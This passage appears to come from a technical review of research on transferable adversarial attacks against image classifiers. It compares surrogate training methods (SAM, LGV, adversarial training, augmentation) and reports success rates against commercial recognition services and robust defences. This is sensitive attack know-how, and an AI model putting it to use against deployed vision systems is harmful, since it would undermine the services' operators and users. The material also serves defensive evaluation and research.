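Zhang and colleagues recommend training for both smoothness and similarity by adding an input-gradient or Jacobian penalty to SAM. At least one of these two combinations has the highest average in every column of their results above. The Jacobian version is the safer choice for attacks with small perturbations, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 95.2%, the same as SAM alone. On the commercial services of Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba, the input-gradient version gave the best untargeted result in five of six settings. With perturbations of 16/255, it fooled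 Alibaba's service on 93.4% of images, compared with 82.6% for adversarial training with a budget of 1 and 68.2% for SAM alone.

SAM may also help with transformer surrogates. Zhang and colleagues attacked two publicly available versions of ViT, one with standard training and one with SAM, and tested the resulting adversarial examples on six convolutional networks. The SAM version was less accurate (80.2% against 84.5%), but attacks made with it had success rates 11 to 32 points higher. However, the standard version was pre-trained on a larger dataset and fine-tuned with strong data augmentation, including Mixup, which made surrogates much worse in Zhang and colleagues' other experiments. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from SAM and how much from leaving out the augmentation.

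Large geometric vicinity (LGV) also uses flat regions, but it collects several models from one. It continues to train a finished network for a few epochs at a high, constant learning rate and saves copies along the way, which the attack then uses in turn. In Gubri and colleagues' ImageNet experiments at 4/255, LGV raised the standard surrogate's average success from 17.8% to 53.5%, slightly more than either large-radius SAM or small-budget training achieved with one model. Averaging the copies' weights into a single network gave 38.7%, so more than half of the gain remained without multiple models, presumably because the average lies in a flatter region than the original.

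LGV adds little to a surrogate that SAM has already improved. Starting from large-radius SAM, it reached 54.7%, and on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 it did worse than when it started from a standard network. Gubri and colleagues suspected that LGV's ordinary training steps were reversing the effect of SAM. Zhang and colleagues found the same conflict on CIFAR-10 and avoided it by using SAM while collecting copies of the surrogate. Against a ResNet-50 at 4/255, a single SAM surrogate had a success rate of 76.8%. Collecting copies with ordinary training lowered this to 70.8%, while collecting them with SAM raised it to 81.5%.

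### Flat weights and flat regions around the adversarial example

A growing line of work uses the word "flat" for something else. SAM makes the loss insensitive to changes in the weights. These newer attacks leave the surrogate's weights alone and look for an adversarial example $x'$ that remains effective when the image itself changes a little. The two ideas are easy to confuse, since both borrow SAM's formula. Let $R(x')$ be the attacker's loss, averaged over the surrogates, which is high when the attack fails. An attack called reverse adversarial perturbation, or RAP, solves

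$$\min_{x'}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} R(x'+\epsilon),$$

with $x'$ kept within the attack budget. At each step it first looks for the small change that would do most to spoil the attack, then improves the attack at that worst point.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, give this idea a theoretical basis. They imagine drawing $K$ surrogates at random from one distribution of models and the target from another. With high probability, the attacker's expected loss on the target is then at most

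$$R(x') + \left[\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} R(x'+\epsilon) - R(x')\right] + \frac{D}{c_1} + c_2 r + C_K.$$

The bracketed term is the sharpness around the adversarial example. $D$ measures how differently surrogates and targets respond to images that fool the surrogates, $r$ is an upper limit on the surrogates' expected loss for such images, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. $C_K$ corrects for having only $K$ surrogates.

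The bound is useful mainly because it separates the effect of the attack, which can reduce the sharpness term, from the effect of choosing and training surrogates, which changes $D$. It is a weak guarantee. $C_K$ has $\sqrt{2(K-1)}$ in its denominator, so it is infinite with a single surrogate, the usual case in the experiments on small training budgets. With ten surrogates, a 224 by 224 colour image and a radius $\rho$ equal to the limit on each colour value, $C_K$ is about 54, although the loss can't exceed 1. A wider neighbourhood reduces $C_K$ but can only increase the worst loss inside it. $D$ also depends on targets that the attacker can't see.

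Zheng and colleagues' attack, DRAP, uses a deliberately varied set of surrogates and computes a separate reverse perturbation for each. They report that it has higher success rates than 23 earlier attacks, and that both the variety and the flatness contribute.

Gubri and colleagues' results suggest that a flat loss around the surrogate's weights and a flat loss around the adversarial example are largely separate advantages. On ImageNet at 4/255, RAP raised the standard surrogate's average success by 8 points, from 17.8% to 26.2%. Large-radius SAM raised it by 31 points, and the two together raised it by 38, almost the sum of the separate gains. RAP might help less with a surrogate from small-budget adversarial training, because that surrogate's loss already changes much more smoothly with the image. Gubri and colleagues didn't test that combination.

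Flatness around an example is also hard to measure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, distinguish two definitions. Zeroth-order flatness is the largest rise in the attacker's loss within a distance $\xi$ of the example, which RAP tries to keep small. First-order flatness is $\xi$ times the largest gradient norm in the same neighbourhood, which another attack penalises. They argue that either can mislead, because a search over too small a neighbourhood can settle at a poor point that only looks flat, and a gradient-based method can mistake a level patch surrounded by steep slopes for a flat region. They call the second problem deceptive flatness, and their attack minimises a weighted sum of the two measures.

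By their own definition, however, first-order flatness is based on the largest gradient in the neighbourhood, so a steep slope inside it would make the measure large. The measure can be misleading only if the slope lies outside the neighbourhood or the attack misses it. The second is likely in practice, because an attack can compute the gradient at only a few points in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Their remedy includes sampling those points in a more varied way, and they report better transfer than six earlier attacks.

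## Surveys of transfer between many trained models

Most of the experiments described so far changed the training of one or two surrogate architectures. Other researchers have collected many trained models, some robust and some standard, and used some to attack others. Their conclusions seem to contradict one another, mainly because they used attacks of different sizes. Their robust models were also trained with perturbation budgets well above the small ones at which transfer peaks.

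### Thirty-six adversarially trained architectures

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures, from small MobileNets to a large vision transformer, with perturbations limited to 2/255 per value. They saved computation with free adversarial training, which repeats each batch of images (four times here) and uses each gradient computation to update both the weights and the perturbation. The standard versions of the same architectures used pre-trained weights from the TensorFlow software library.

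For the transfer tests, Awad and colleagues used four small architectures as surrogates and eight large ones as targets, each in a standard and a robust version. They attacked 2,000 images with a limit of 16/255. Their attack replaces the ordinary gradient with integrated gradients, which for each value $x_i$ of the image are

$$IG_i = x_i\cdot\frac{1}{s}\sum_{k=1}^{s}\frac{\partial f\left(\frac{k}{s}x\right)}{\partial x_i}.$$

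This averages the gradient of the model's output $f$ over $s$ copies of the image (here $s = 20$), ranging in brightness from nearly black to normal. The attack accumulates these averages across steps as momentum and changes the image in the direction of the sign of the total.

Each row of the table is an average over 32 pairs of models. Lower accuracy after the attack means better transfer. The last column is accuracy after the attack divided by accuracy before it.

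| Surrogate | Target | Target accuracy before attack (%) | After attack (%) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | Robust | 64.3 | 13.16 | 20% |
| Robust | Standard | 78.3 | 26.58 | 34% |
| Standard | Robust | 64.3 | 48.09 | 75% |
| Standard | Standard | 78.3 | 32.88 | 42% |

Awad and colleagues call this a paradox, because a defence that protects a model also makes it a better tool for attacking others. The effect is largest between robust models. Robust targets are less accurate before the attack, which explains part of their low score, but they also keep the smallest share of their accuracy.

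However, these targets are robust only to much smaller attacks. A direct PGD attack of 2/255 cuts the robust DenseNet121's accuracy from 63.5% to 33.3%, and one of 5/255 cuts it to 8.1%. At 16/255, eight times the training budget, a direct attack would presumably reduce accuracy to almost zero. The result therefore shows that attacks from robust surrogates are nearly as effective as direct attacks when the target cannot withstand a direct attack of that size.

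Robust surrogates lower the accuracy of standard targets by only 6 points more than standard surrogates do. They do better in 27 of the 32 pairs. Four of the five exceptions involve related architectures: DenseNet121 attacking DenseNet201, EfficientNet-B0 attacking EfficientNet-B7, ViT-Tiny attacking ViT-Base, and EfficientNet-B0 attacking MobileNetV3, which borrows from EfficientNet's design. An attacker who knows the target's family may therefore do better with a standard surrogate of a related architecture.

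The advantage also depends on the kind of target. When robust convolutional surrogates replace standard ones, the accuracy of the standard ViT-Base falls from 52% to 35%, while the average accuracy of the seven standard convolutional targets falls only from 27% to 22%.

The training budget may explain this difference. A limit of 2/255 permits an L2 length of up to 3.04 here, far above the 0.1 or so at which transfer to convolutional targets peaks. L∞ training is milder than this maximum suggests, but the robust ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 60.6%, slightly below the 62.8% that Salman and colleagues obtained with an L2 budget of 3. The recipes differ, so the comparison is rough. If these surrogates are past the peak for convolutional targets, they should improve transfer modestly to those targets and more to a transformer, since transfer to transformers peaks at larger budgets. Awad and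 colleagues used only one training budget, so they could not test whether a smaller one would produce better surrogates.

Awad and colleagues trained all the robust convolutional networks with one recipe, while the standard networks came ready-made from different developers. The shared recipe could make the robust networks more alike for reasons unrelated to robustness. Retraining the standard networks with that recipe would show how much the shared recipe matters.

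### What the attribution maps can explain

Awad and colleagues also used integrated gradients for their original purpose, showing which parts of an image influence a model. On a photograph of an ostrich, the robust DenseNet121 responds mainly to the head, body and legs, while the standard version responds to feather texture and patches of background. Awad and colleagues conclude that robust models rely on meaningful features that most models share, so perturbing those features fools many models at once.

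This is plausible, and close to the explanation that Springer and colleagues gave for small budgets, but the maps are weak evidence for it. They cover a few example images, and Awad and colleagues did not measure whether surrogates with more object-centred maps transfer better. The standard EfficientNet-B0 fits the explanation, because it has unusually broad maps and is the best of the four standard surrogates, but it differs from the rest in many other ways.

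The explanation also doesn't account for Springer and colleagues' finding that transfer to standard targets declines as the training budget grows. If meaningful features were all that mattered, transfer should keep improving. A feature can be meaningful to a person but have little influence on a standard network's output.

### Defended and undefended surrogates

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine transfer attacks across 181 models. The defended models came from RobustBench, the public leaderboard, and most of the others came from standard software collections. They used RobustBench's perturbation limits, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the targets' average error rates in percent over the nine attacks. The defended surrogate is the one with median robustness.

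| Surrogate | CIFAR-10, undefended targets | CIFAR-10, defended targets | ImageNet, undefended targets | ImageNet, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 6.0 | 12.3 | 24.2 | 28.3 |
| Undefended | 77.4 | 14.8 | 57.4 | 30.0 |
| Defended | 26.8 | 21.3 | 32.4 | 32.6 |

Attackers do best when they match the defender's choice. This agrees with what Awad and colleagues found for defended targets, but is the opposite, by a wide margin, of what they found for undefended ones.

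The LGV attack, which trains the surrogate further before using it, is an exception. Its error rate on undefended CIFAR-10 targets is 95.5% when it starts from the most robust surrogate and 98.4% when it starts from an undefended one. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the extra training, which uses no adversarial examples, removes the surrogate's robustness. If so, a strongly defended model is a poor surrogate only when the attacker uses it without further training.

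Fenaux and colleagues also asked whether more robust surrogates transfer better to defended targets. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten to attack all the other defended models. For the nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and its success lay between −0.5 and 0.5, and they conclude that robustness matters little.

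That conclusion is too strong for ten surrogates. With so few, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. The ten also differ in architecture, training data and type of defence, any of which could hide an effect of robustness. Because they all come from a leaderboard for strong defences, the test does not cover surrogates with a small training budget or standard targets. The result does not conflict with the sweeps, which varied the budget of a single architecture.

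### Why attack size changes the answer

The next table shows how much the targets' average error rate changes when a robust surrogate replaces a standard one. Fenaux and colleagues' defended surrogates are again those with median robustness.

| Experiment | Limit the defences were built for | Attack limit | Change on standard targets | Change on robust targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet | 2/255 | 16/255 | +6 points | +35 points |
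| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet | 4/255 | 4/255 | −25 points | +3 points |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 8/255 | −51 points | +6 points |

Awad and colleagues attacked with perturbations eight times the budget used in training, so their robust surrogates were still easy to fool. Fenaux and colleagues' surrogates were trained to withstand attacks of exactly the size used, so many of the attacks failed on the surrogate itself. The two studies also used different models and attacks, so this comparison alone can't establish that attack size is the reason their results differ.

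Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, where they changed the attack size while keeping the models fixed. They tested four versions of a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, that differed only in the image encoder. One used the standard CLIP encoder and three used adversarially trained encoders. Attacks made with the robust encoders fooled the CLIP version on at most 2.4% of images at 4/255 and on 28% to 31% at 16/255. The success rate of a direct attack on the CLIP version rose much less, from 35.0% to 39.6%. The larger budget therefore mainly helped attacks that used robust surrogates. Attacks made with the CLIP version almost always failed on the robust versions at both sizes, while attacks made with one robust version fooled the others fairly often.

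For ordinary classifiers, the same researchers found little transfer at 4/255 between a standard and a robust ResNet-50. PGD examples made on the robust network fooled the standard one on 5.6% of images, and the reverse attack succeeded on 0.4%. Even a direct attack on the robust network succeeded on only 32.2%. At 16/255, PGD on a robust Swin transformer fooled four standard classifiers on 78.5% of images on average. PGD on a standard ResNet-50, one of those four, fooled the other three on 6.2%. The two surrogates also differ in architecture, so robustness may account for only part of the difference.

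### Genuine transfer or a damaged image?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues see the 78.5% as a reason for caution about tests at 16/255, because a change of that size may damage the image's content enough to confuse many models, even if the models share no weakness. They recommend untargeted attacks of 4/255, or targeted attacks, which are unlikely to benefit from generic damage.

An earlier survey of commercial services gives some support to this concern. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the image recognition services of Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu with 180 combinations of surrogate and attack, allowing changes of up to 0.1, or 25.5 grey levels. The misclassification rate had a correlation above 0.8 with the L2 length of the perturbation, but at most 0.41 with the largest change to any one value.

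To test whether length was the cause, Mao and colleagues changed every colour value by exactly 0.1, up or down at random, and redrew the pattern up to 1,000 times for each image until it fooled the surrogate. Google's service misclassified 39.1% of the resulting images and Amazon's misclassified 16.5%, compared with averages of 23.2% and 7.1% over all the surrogates and attacks in the main experiment. Random noise of this size can therefore cause many misclassifications without the use of gradients.

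Damage to the image can't fully explain the robust Swin's success, because PGD on the standard ResNet-50 had the same perturbation limit and hardly transferred. The direction of the change clearly matters. Perhaps a robust surrogate directs the attack towards changes that spoil the visible object, in which case damage to the image and shared features are two descriptions of the same thing. Showing the attacked images to people would help to distinguish the two explanations. The distinction matters less to a defender, as long as people can still recognise the object.

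Mao and colleagues also tested adversarially trained surrogates and found no strong link between adversarial training and attack success. In their regressions, adversarial training raised misclassification by about 1 percentage point in object recognition and lowered success by about 2 points in classifying faces by gender. For comparison, a single-step sign attack raised object misclassification by 7 points over their baseline attack.

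This null result is weak evidence about adversarially trained surrogates in general. For object recognition, half the surrogates started from pre-trained weights, and Mao and colleagues retrained only their last layer, so adversarial training could not change the features in earlier layers. The other half were trained from scratch on about 4,000 photographs. The regressions also recorded only whether a surrogate was adversarially trained, not the perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues later attacked three of the same companies' services with surrogates whose whole network was adversarially trained, and found that a moderate budget helped.

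### Do robust models share a weakness?

Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that breaking one defence may expose others of the same kind, though their results for adversarially trained classifiers are more modest. They took four robust networks with different architectures and attacked each with examples made on the others. At 4/255, transferred PGD examples succeeded on 5.8% of images on average, while direct attacks succeeded on 14% to 42%, depending on the network. Transferred examples succeeded 10% to 32% as often as direct attacks on the same target. At 16/255, the average transfer success rate rose to 37.2%. Robust classifiers seem to share weaknesses, but at 4/255 the defence still works on most images.

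The most worrying result concerns purifiers, programs that clean an image before it reaches an ordinary classifier. Examples made with one purifier at 4/255 succeeded 80.4% of the time on average across eight other purifiers and the classifier with no purifier. But all of these systems used the same standard ResNet-50, and the attacker had its weights. Wang, Zheng and colleagues reply that a shared classifier does not guarantee transfer, since examples made through a simple averaging filter fooled one of the stronger purifiers on only 7.4% of images. That is a fair point, but the shared classifier must still have made the attack easier, so the 80.4% figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate for independently trained robust classifiers.

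They also compared networks directly using adversarial sensitivity maps, which show whether a small increase in each colour value would raise the loss, lower it, or hardly affect it. Maps from robust classifiers resembled one another, while standard classifiers' maps had almost nothing in common with each other or with the robust ones. A value counts as hardly affecting the loss if its gradient is below a fixed size. High confidence by itself also shrinks gradients, so it could account for some of the difference. Repeating the comparison with the same share of values marked as hardly affecting the loss in every network would remove this problem.

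### What this means for defenders

Against a standard target, strongly robust surrogates produce less effective attacks than standard surrogates when perturbations are small, and somewhat more effective ones when perturbations are large. Against a robust target, they usually produce more effective attacks at either size.

Tests with standard surrogates can make a defence look safer than it is. The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues uses a standard ResNet-50 as its default surrogate, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. Replacing the plain iterated attack with a much stronger one raises success on a standard Swin transformer from 15.7% to 70.9%, but on an adversarially trained target only from 39.7% to 49.7%. Much of that 39.7% may be images the target misclassifies even without an attack, since the benchmark counts every wrong answer as a success. Awad and colleagues' results at the same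 limit suggest that attacks from a robust surrogate would succeed far more often, so the small increase doesn't show that adversarial training nearly stops transfer attacks.

Their averages imply that a weak defence can be worse than none. Attacks from a standard surrogate leave robust targets with 48% accuracy and standard targets with 33%, while attacks from a robust surrogate leave them with 13% and 27%. An attacker who can choose will use the robust surrogate against either target, so the defender is better off with a standard model. This applies to attacks eight times as large as the training budget. In Fenaux and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, where the defences match the attack, a defended model is a much better choice.

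Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to study whether a developer should reveal that a model is defended. The table shows the target's error rate on ImageNet under VNI-FGSM, an iterated attack with momentum and one of the stronger attacks.

| Surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2 | 30.0 |
| Defended | 34.8 | 36.4 |

If the defender announces a defended model, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.4%. A defender who keeps the choice secret can do slightly better by using the undefended model 21.5% of the time. Both surrogates then produce the same average error rate, 36.1%, so secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points in this case. Across nine attacks and two datasets, the reduction ranges from 0 to 1.04 points. When the attacker can also choose the attack, the reduction is 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero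 on CIFAR-10.

Fenaux and colleagues present this as a conflict between transparency and security. The conflict exists in their game, but differences this small could easily disappear with another sample of models, so they are hardly a reason to hide the existence of a defence.

Publishing a robust model's weights is riskier than disclosing that it is defended. But an attacker needs only one good surrogate, and Salman and colleagues released their ImageNet models, including those trained with small perturbation budgets, in 2020. One more general-purpose robust model therefore adds little to what attackers already have, although Awad and colleagues worry that widespread adversarial training will supply them with powerful surrogates. Withholding such a model would also deprive other researchers of a model to test defences on.

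The risk is greater when a developer releases a robust model and deploys a near copy, because the released model is then an unusually good surrogate for attackers. In Awad and colleagues' experiment, attacks built on robust convolutional surrogates reduced accuracy to 9% on robust convolutional targets and 19% on the robust ViT-Base. Attacks built on the robust ViT-Tiny reduced ViT-Base's accuracy to 7%. Deploying a model with a different architecture helps only a little at this attack size.

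Awad and colleagues propose that evaluations of a robust model should also measure how well attacks crafted on it transfer. This would be useful before a release if the tests cover several attack sizes and both kinds of target, since a single score could suggest either strong or weak transfer. Developers should also attack their own deployed model using public robust surrogates, including those trained with small budgets. Wang, Zheng and colleagues recommend training defences to have different weaknesses, much as Yang and colleagues did within an ensemble. That would address the problem more directly than secrecy, although a developer can only make a model differ from known surrogates.

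## Clean accuracy and transferability

The surrogates that transfer best after adversarial training are slightly less accurate than standard ones, but the evidence doesn't support a general trade-off between clean accuracy and transferability. Some training methods raise both, some lower both, and some change one while barely affecting the other.

### Accuracy and transfer at each ImageNet budget

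Springer and colleagues attacked the ResNet-50 models that Salman and colleagues trained, so we can pair each model's clean accuracy with its value as a surrogate. We have exact success rates for targeted attacks at three of the ten budgets. The feature-copying test covers all ten, and the table gives its average cosines for the eight convolutional targets and the four transformers.

| Training budget (L2) | Clean accuracy (%) | Targeted success, convolutional (%) | Feature cosine, convolutional | Feature cosine, transformers |
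|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 75.8 | 43.2 | 0.400 | 0.174 |
| 0.01 | 75.7 | – | 0.443 | 0.197 |
| 0.03 | 75.8 | – | 0.461 | 0.216 |
| 0.05 | 75.6 | – | 0.496 | 0.235 |
| 0.1 | 74.8 | 72.6 | 0.539 | 0.287 |
| 0.25 | 74.1 | – | 0.528 | 0.299 |
| 0.5 | 73.2 | – | 0.523 | 0.309 |
| 1 | 70.4 | 57.4 | 0.496 | 0.308 |
| 3 | 62.8 | – | 0.410 | 0.238 |
| 5 | 56.1 | – | 0.369 | 0.204 |

At a budget of 0.1, targeted success rises by 29 points while accuracy falls by only one point, and much of the benefit may be possible with an even smaller loss of accuracy. Up to a budget of 0.05, accuracy stays within 0.2 points of the standard model's, a difference that chance could produce. At that budget, the convolutional cosine has already made about 70% of its rise.

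As the budget rises beyond 0.1, the surrogate's accuracy and its transfer to convolutional targets both fall. Transformer targets are a partial exception, since their average cosine peaks at a budget of 0.5, where the surrogate's accuracy is 2.6 points below the standard model's.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to a surrogate's value. Models trained with budgets of 0.05 and 1 have the same convolutional cosine, although their accuracies differ by five points. The standard model and the model with a budget of 3 have similar cosines, but their accuracies differ by 13 points. The cosine is itself only a rough substitute for the success rate. As the budget rises from 0.1 to 1, the success rate loses about half of its gain over the standard surrogate, while the cosine loses less than a third.

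### Correlations across many surrogates

Zhang and colleagues correlated clean accuracy with transfer success across their surrogates for each combination of eight targets and three attack budgets. The 24 correlations range from −0.26 to 0.29, so accuracy alone never explains more than about 8% of the variance in success.

All eight correlations are positive at 4/255, with an average of 0.15, and negative at 16/255, with an average of −0.17. One possible reason is that the less accurate surrogates include those with large training budgets or strong gradient penalties. These surrogates resist many small attacks but can do well when the attack is large.

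We should expect weak correlations in this collection because Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept their surrogates accurate. They trained the CIFAR-10 networks for 200 epochs, started the ImageNette networks from pre-trained weights, and limited the strength of each gradient penalty so that accuracy stayed above 90%. When accuracy varies by only a few points, other differences between training methods can easily hide its effect. The correlations therefore show that a little extra accuracy doesn't reliably make a good classifier a better surrogate, but not that a bad classifier would work just as well.

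For the ResNet-50 models in the table above, the correlation between accuracy and the convolutional cosine depends on the range of budgets. It is about 0.6 across all ten budgets, but about −0.7 across the seven budgets up to 0.5, where accuracy stays above 73%. The samples are small, but the change of sign follows from the shape of the curve. The narrow range covers mostly the rise in transfer, and the full range adds the long decline in both accuracy and transfer.

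The correlation between accuracy and transfer also depends on the mix of training methods. Zhang and colleagues list the accuracies of 16 CIFAR-10 surrogates. Among these, the correlation between accuracy and untargeted attack success on VGG16 at 8/255 is about −0.7, while for their whole collection it is −0.1. Eight of the 16 use data augmentation, which usually raises accuracy and lowers transfer, so a collection with fewer such surrogates would give a different correlation.

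### Do models that generalise better transfer better?

A classifier generalises well if it does about as well on new images as on its training images. The usual measure is the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Intuitively, a surrogate with a small gap should also produce adversarial examples that work on new models, because it has learned less that is specific to its training set.

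Wang and Farnia, in *On the Role of Generalization in Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, defend this idea with a theorem and experiments. They treat transfer as a game in which the attacker chooses a rule $\delta$ for perturbing images, and the defender then picks the best classifier $f$ from a class $\mathcal F$. The attack's transferability is the lowest average loss that the defender can achieve:

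$$T(\delta) = \min_{f\in\mathcal F}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(f(x+\delta(x,y)),\,y\right)\right].$$

The theorem bounds the difference between the transfer score on the training images and the score on new ones. The bound tightens with more training images and loosens as the spectral norms of the surrogate's weight matrices grow. (A matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch a vector.) This is a reason to keep those norms small, but a small difference doesn't guarantee good transfer. Both scores could be low, as they would be for an attack that barely changed the images.

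The experiments are more direct. Wang and Farnia capped the spectral norm of every weight matrix $W$ at a value $\beta$ by replacing it with

$$\widetilde W = \frac{W}{\max\left(1,\ \|W\|_2/\beta\right)}.$$

The surrogates and targets were trained on separate halves of the data, and the success rates cover only images that the target had classified correctly before the attack. With an Inception surrogate on CIFAR-10, the cap reduced the generalisation gap from 51 to 26 points and raised the transfer success rate of PGD on VGG-16 from 10.4% to 15.0%. On photographs of house numbers, the gap fell from 34 to 12 points and the success rate rose from 19.3% to 33.9%. Early stopping also reduced the gap and improved transfer. The changes were in the same direction for all three datasets, both surrogate architectures and both targets.

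The consistency is impressive, but Wang and Farnia had trained all these surrogates adversarially, and the gaps are much larger than the 4 to 7 points for Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. If the 51-point gap refers to clean accuracy, the Inception surrogate classified at most 49% of test images correctly. If it refers to accuracy under attack, it measures how well robustness generalises. In both cases the networks were badly overfitted, so less overfitting could easily help, and the results are weak evidence about surrogates that are already accurate.

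### Augmentation raises accuracy and harms transfer

Zhang and colleagues' augmented surrogates are the clearest counterexample. The table gives clean accuracy and untargeted success on VGG16 at 8/255, both in percent, for the mildest and strongest versions of each augmentation.

| Surrogate training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 success | ImageNette accuracy | ImageNette success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
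| Standard | 94.4 | 71.4 | 96.7 | 28.7 |
| Cutout, mildest | 95.1 | 71.9 | 96.9 | 28.3 |
| Cutout, strongest | 95.8 | 53.1 | 97.0 | 25.1 |
| Mixup, mildest | 95.0 | 49.1 | 97.1 | 20.7 |
| Mixup, strongest | 96.1 | 27.6 | 97.6 | 11.5 |
| CutMix, mildest | 95.5 | 37.6 | 97.1 | 16.5 |
| CutMix, strongest | 95.9 | 15.7 | 97.7 | 8.9 |
| Label smoothing, mildest | 94.8 | 44.8 | 97.5 | 13.2 |
| Label smoothing, strongest | 94.4 | 46.8 | 98.0 | 9.1 |

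On CIFAR-10, the networks trained with the strongest Mixup and the strongest CutMix have the smallest and second-smallest generalisation gaps, and they are also the two worst surrogates in the table. CutMix raises accuracy by 1.5 points and cuts the success rate from 71.4% to 15.7%. All these networks fit their training images almost perfectly, so the gap is just the test error, which the accuracy column already gives.

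On ImageNette, the gap between training and test accuracy is hard to interpret. With the strongest CutMix, training accuracy is 15 points below test accuracy, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues measured it on the augmented images. Higher accuracy still does not guarantee better transferability, since the most accurate surrogate, trained with strong label smoothing, is one of the two that transfer worst.

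Training a surrogate with augmentation also tends to reduce transfer when the target was trained the same way. Against a VGG16 trained with CutMix, the standard surrogate succeeded on 79.5% of images and a CutMix surrogate on 54.6%. Mixup and label smoothing gave similar results, and Cutout was the only case in which the matching surrogate did slightly better. Against Baidu's commercial service, switching the surrogate from standard training to CutMix reduced untargeted success at 16/255 from 53.8% to 35.0%.

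The size of the loss in transferability depends partly on the attack. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, PGD examples from the strongest Mixup surrogate fool VGG16 on 49.1% of images, and AutoAttack examples on 60.5%. Examples from the standard surrogate fool it on 90.6% with PGD and 81.0% with AutoAttack. The Mixup surrogate is therefore worse with either attack, but the gap is 41.5 percentage points with PGD and 20.5 with AutoAttack.

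Higher accuracy does not necessarily make a surrogate worse. Mild Cutout adds 0.7 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and leaves transfer unchanged. SAM raises accuracy to 95.2% and attack success on VGG16 to 94.1%. It is nearly as accurate as the strongest CutMix, and its attacks succeed six times as often. The Jacobian penalty, which discourages steep changes in the class scores, leaves accuracy at 94.5% and raises success to 91.3%. An input-gradient penalty lowers accuracy to 92.8% and raises success to 93.2%. Transfer can thus improve while the generalisation gap shrinks, stays the same or grows.

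Gubri and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 accuracy was 94.5% with standard training, 95.3% with SAM at its usual radius, and 94.6% with SAM at the large radius they tuned for transfer. The large radius loses nearly all of SAM's gain in accuracy but produces a better surrogate than the usual radius.

### Why spectral normalisation helps

Zhang and colleagues reply to Wang and Farnia that spectral normalisation helps transfer by making the surrogate smoother, and that the smaller generalisation gap is a side effect. For a network with ReLU units and class scores $f$, the product of the layers' spectral norms limits how fast the scores can change with the image:

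$$\|\nabla_x f(x)\|_2 \le \prod_i \|W_i\|_2.$$

Capping the norms therefore has some of the effect of a Jacobian penalty. This argument is incomplete, because the bound is loose and a shorter gradient doesn't by itself change the direction of an attack. It is still convincing, because the Jacobian penalty improves transfer while accuracy stays nearly constant, which shows that this kind of smoothing can improve transfer without better generalisation.

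The early stopping results also fit the reply better than the original claim. Wang and Farnia stopped training when performance on held-out images was best. In Gubri and colleagues' experiments with standard training, transfer peaked well before clean accuracy did. Stopping early helped transfer in both studies, but it improved performance on new images in the first and reduced it in the second. One could settle the matter by repeating the spectral normalisation experiment on accurate surrogates with standard training and comparing networks with equal test accuracy but different spectral norms.

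### Accuracy, robustness and usefulness as a surrogate

Clean accuracy, robustness and usefulness as a surrogate are different quantities, and much of the confusion about them comes from treating them as one. Clean accuracy depends on the model and the images. Robustness also depends on the size and type of the attack, so a model can be robust at 1/255 and fail completely at 16/255. Usefulness as a surrogate depends on all of these and on the target, so a model has no single transfer score.

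Clean accuracy, robustness and transferability do not rise and fall together in the ResNet-50 models. The model trained with a budget of 0.1 is almost as accurate as the standard model, and both are fragile against a 16/255 attack, yet it is a much better surrogate for standard convolutional targets. The model trained with a budget of 3 is more robust, but its advantage as a surrogate is mainly against robust targets.

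Adversarial training with a large perturbation budget often makes a network better for fine-tuning on a new task, but worse as a surrogate for attacking standard convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network for a new task need not fit its original data closely, whereas an attack must change how the target model classifies an image, moving it out of one class or into another. A surrogate that fits the original data poorly is less useful for finding such a change. This explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it.

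### Choosing a training budget

An ImageNet classifier adversarially trained as a defence with a budget of about 0.1 will probably lose little accuracy and gain little protection against attacks of 8/255 or 16/255. It will also be an unusually good surrogate for attacking other people's standard classifiers. Accuracy figures don't show this, which is another reason to measure transfer before releasing a model, as Awad and colleagues propose.

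When someone trains a surrogate only to test a defence, losing a few points of accuracy doesn't matter if the attacks improve, because nobody will deploy the surrogate. A budget near 0.1 is a sensible start for standard convolutional targets on ImageNet, and 0.5 to 1 for transformers. If the target is adversarially trained, the tester should include surrogates with a similar or larger budget, even though their accuracy may be more than ten points lower.

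The tester should choose between surrogates by measuring transfer to a separate set of models, as Gubri and colleagues did when they tuned SAM, using the intended attack and perturbation size. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, as is normal for a classifier, could easily select a network trained with Mixup or CutMix, whose attacks would transfer so poorly that almost any defence would look strong.
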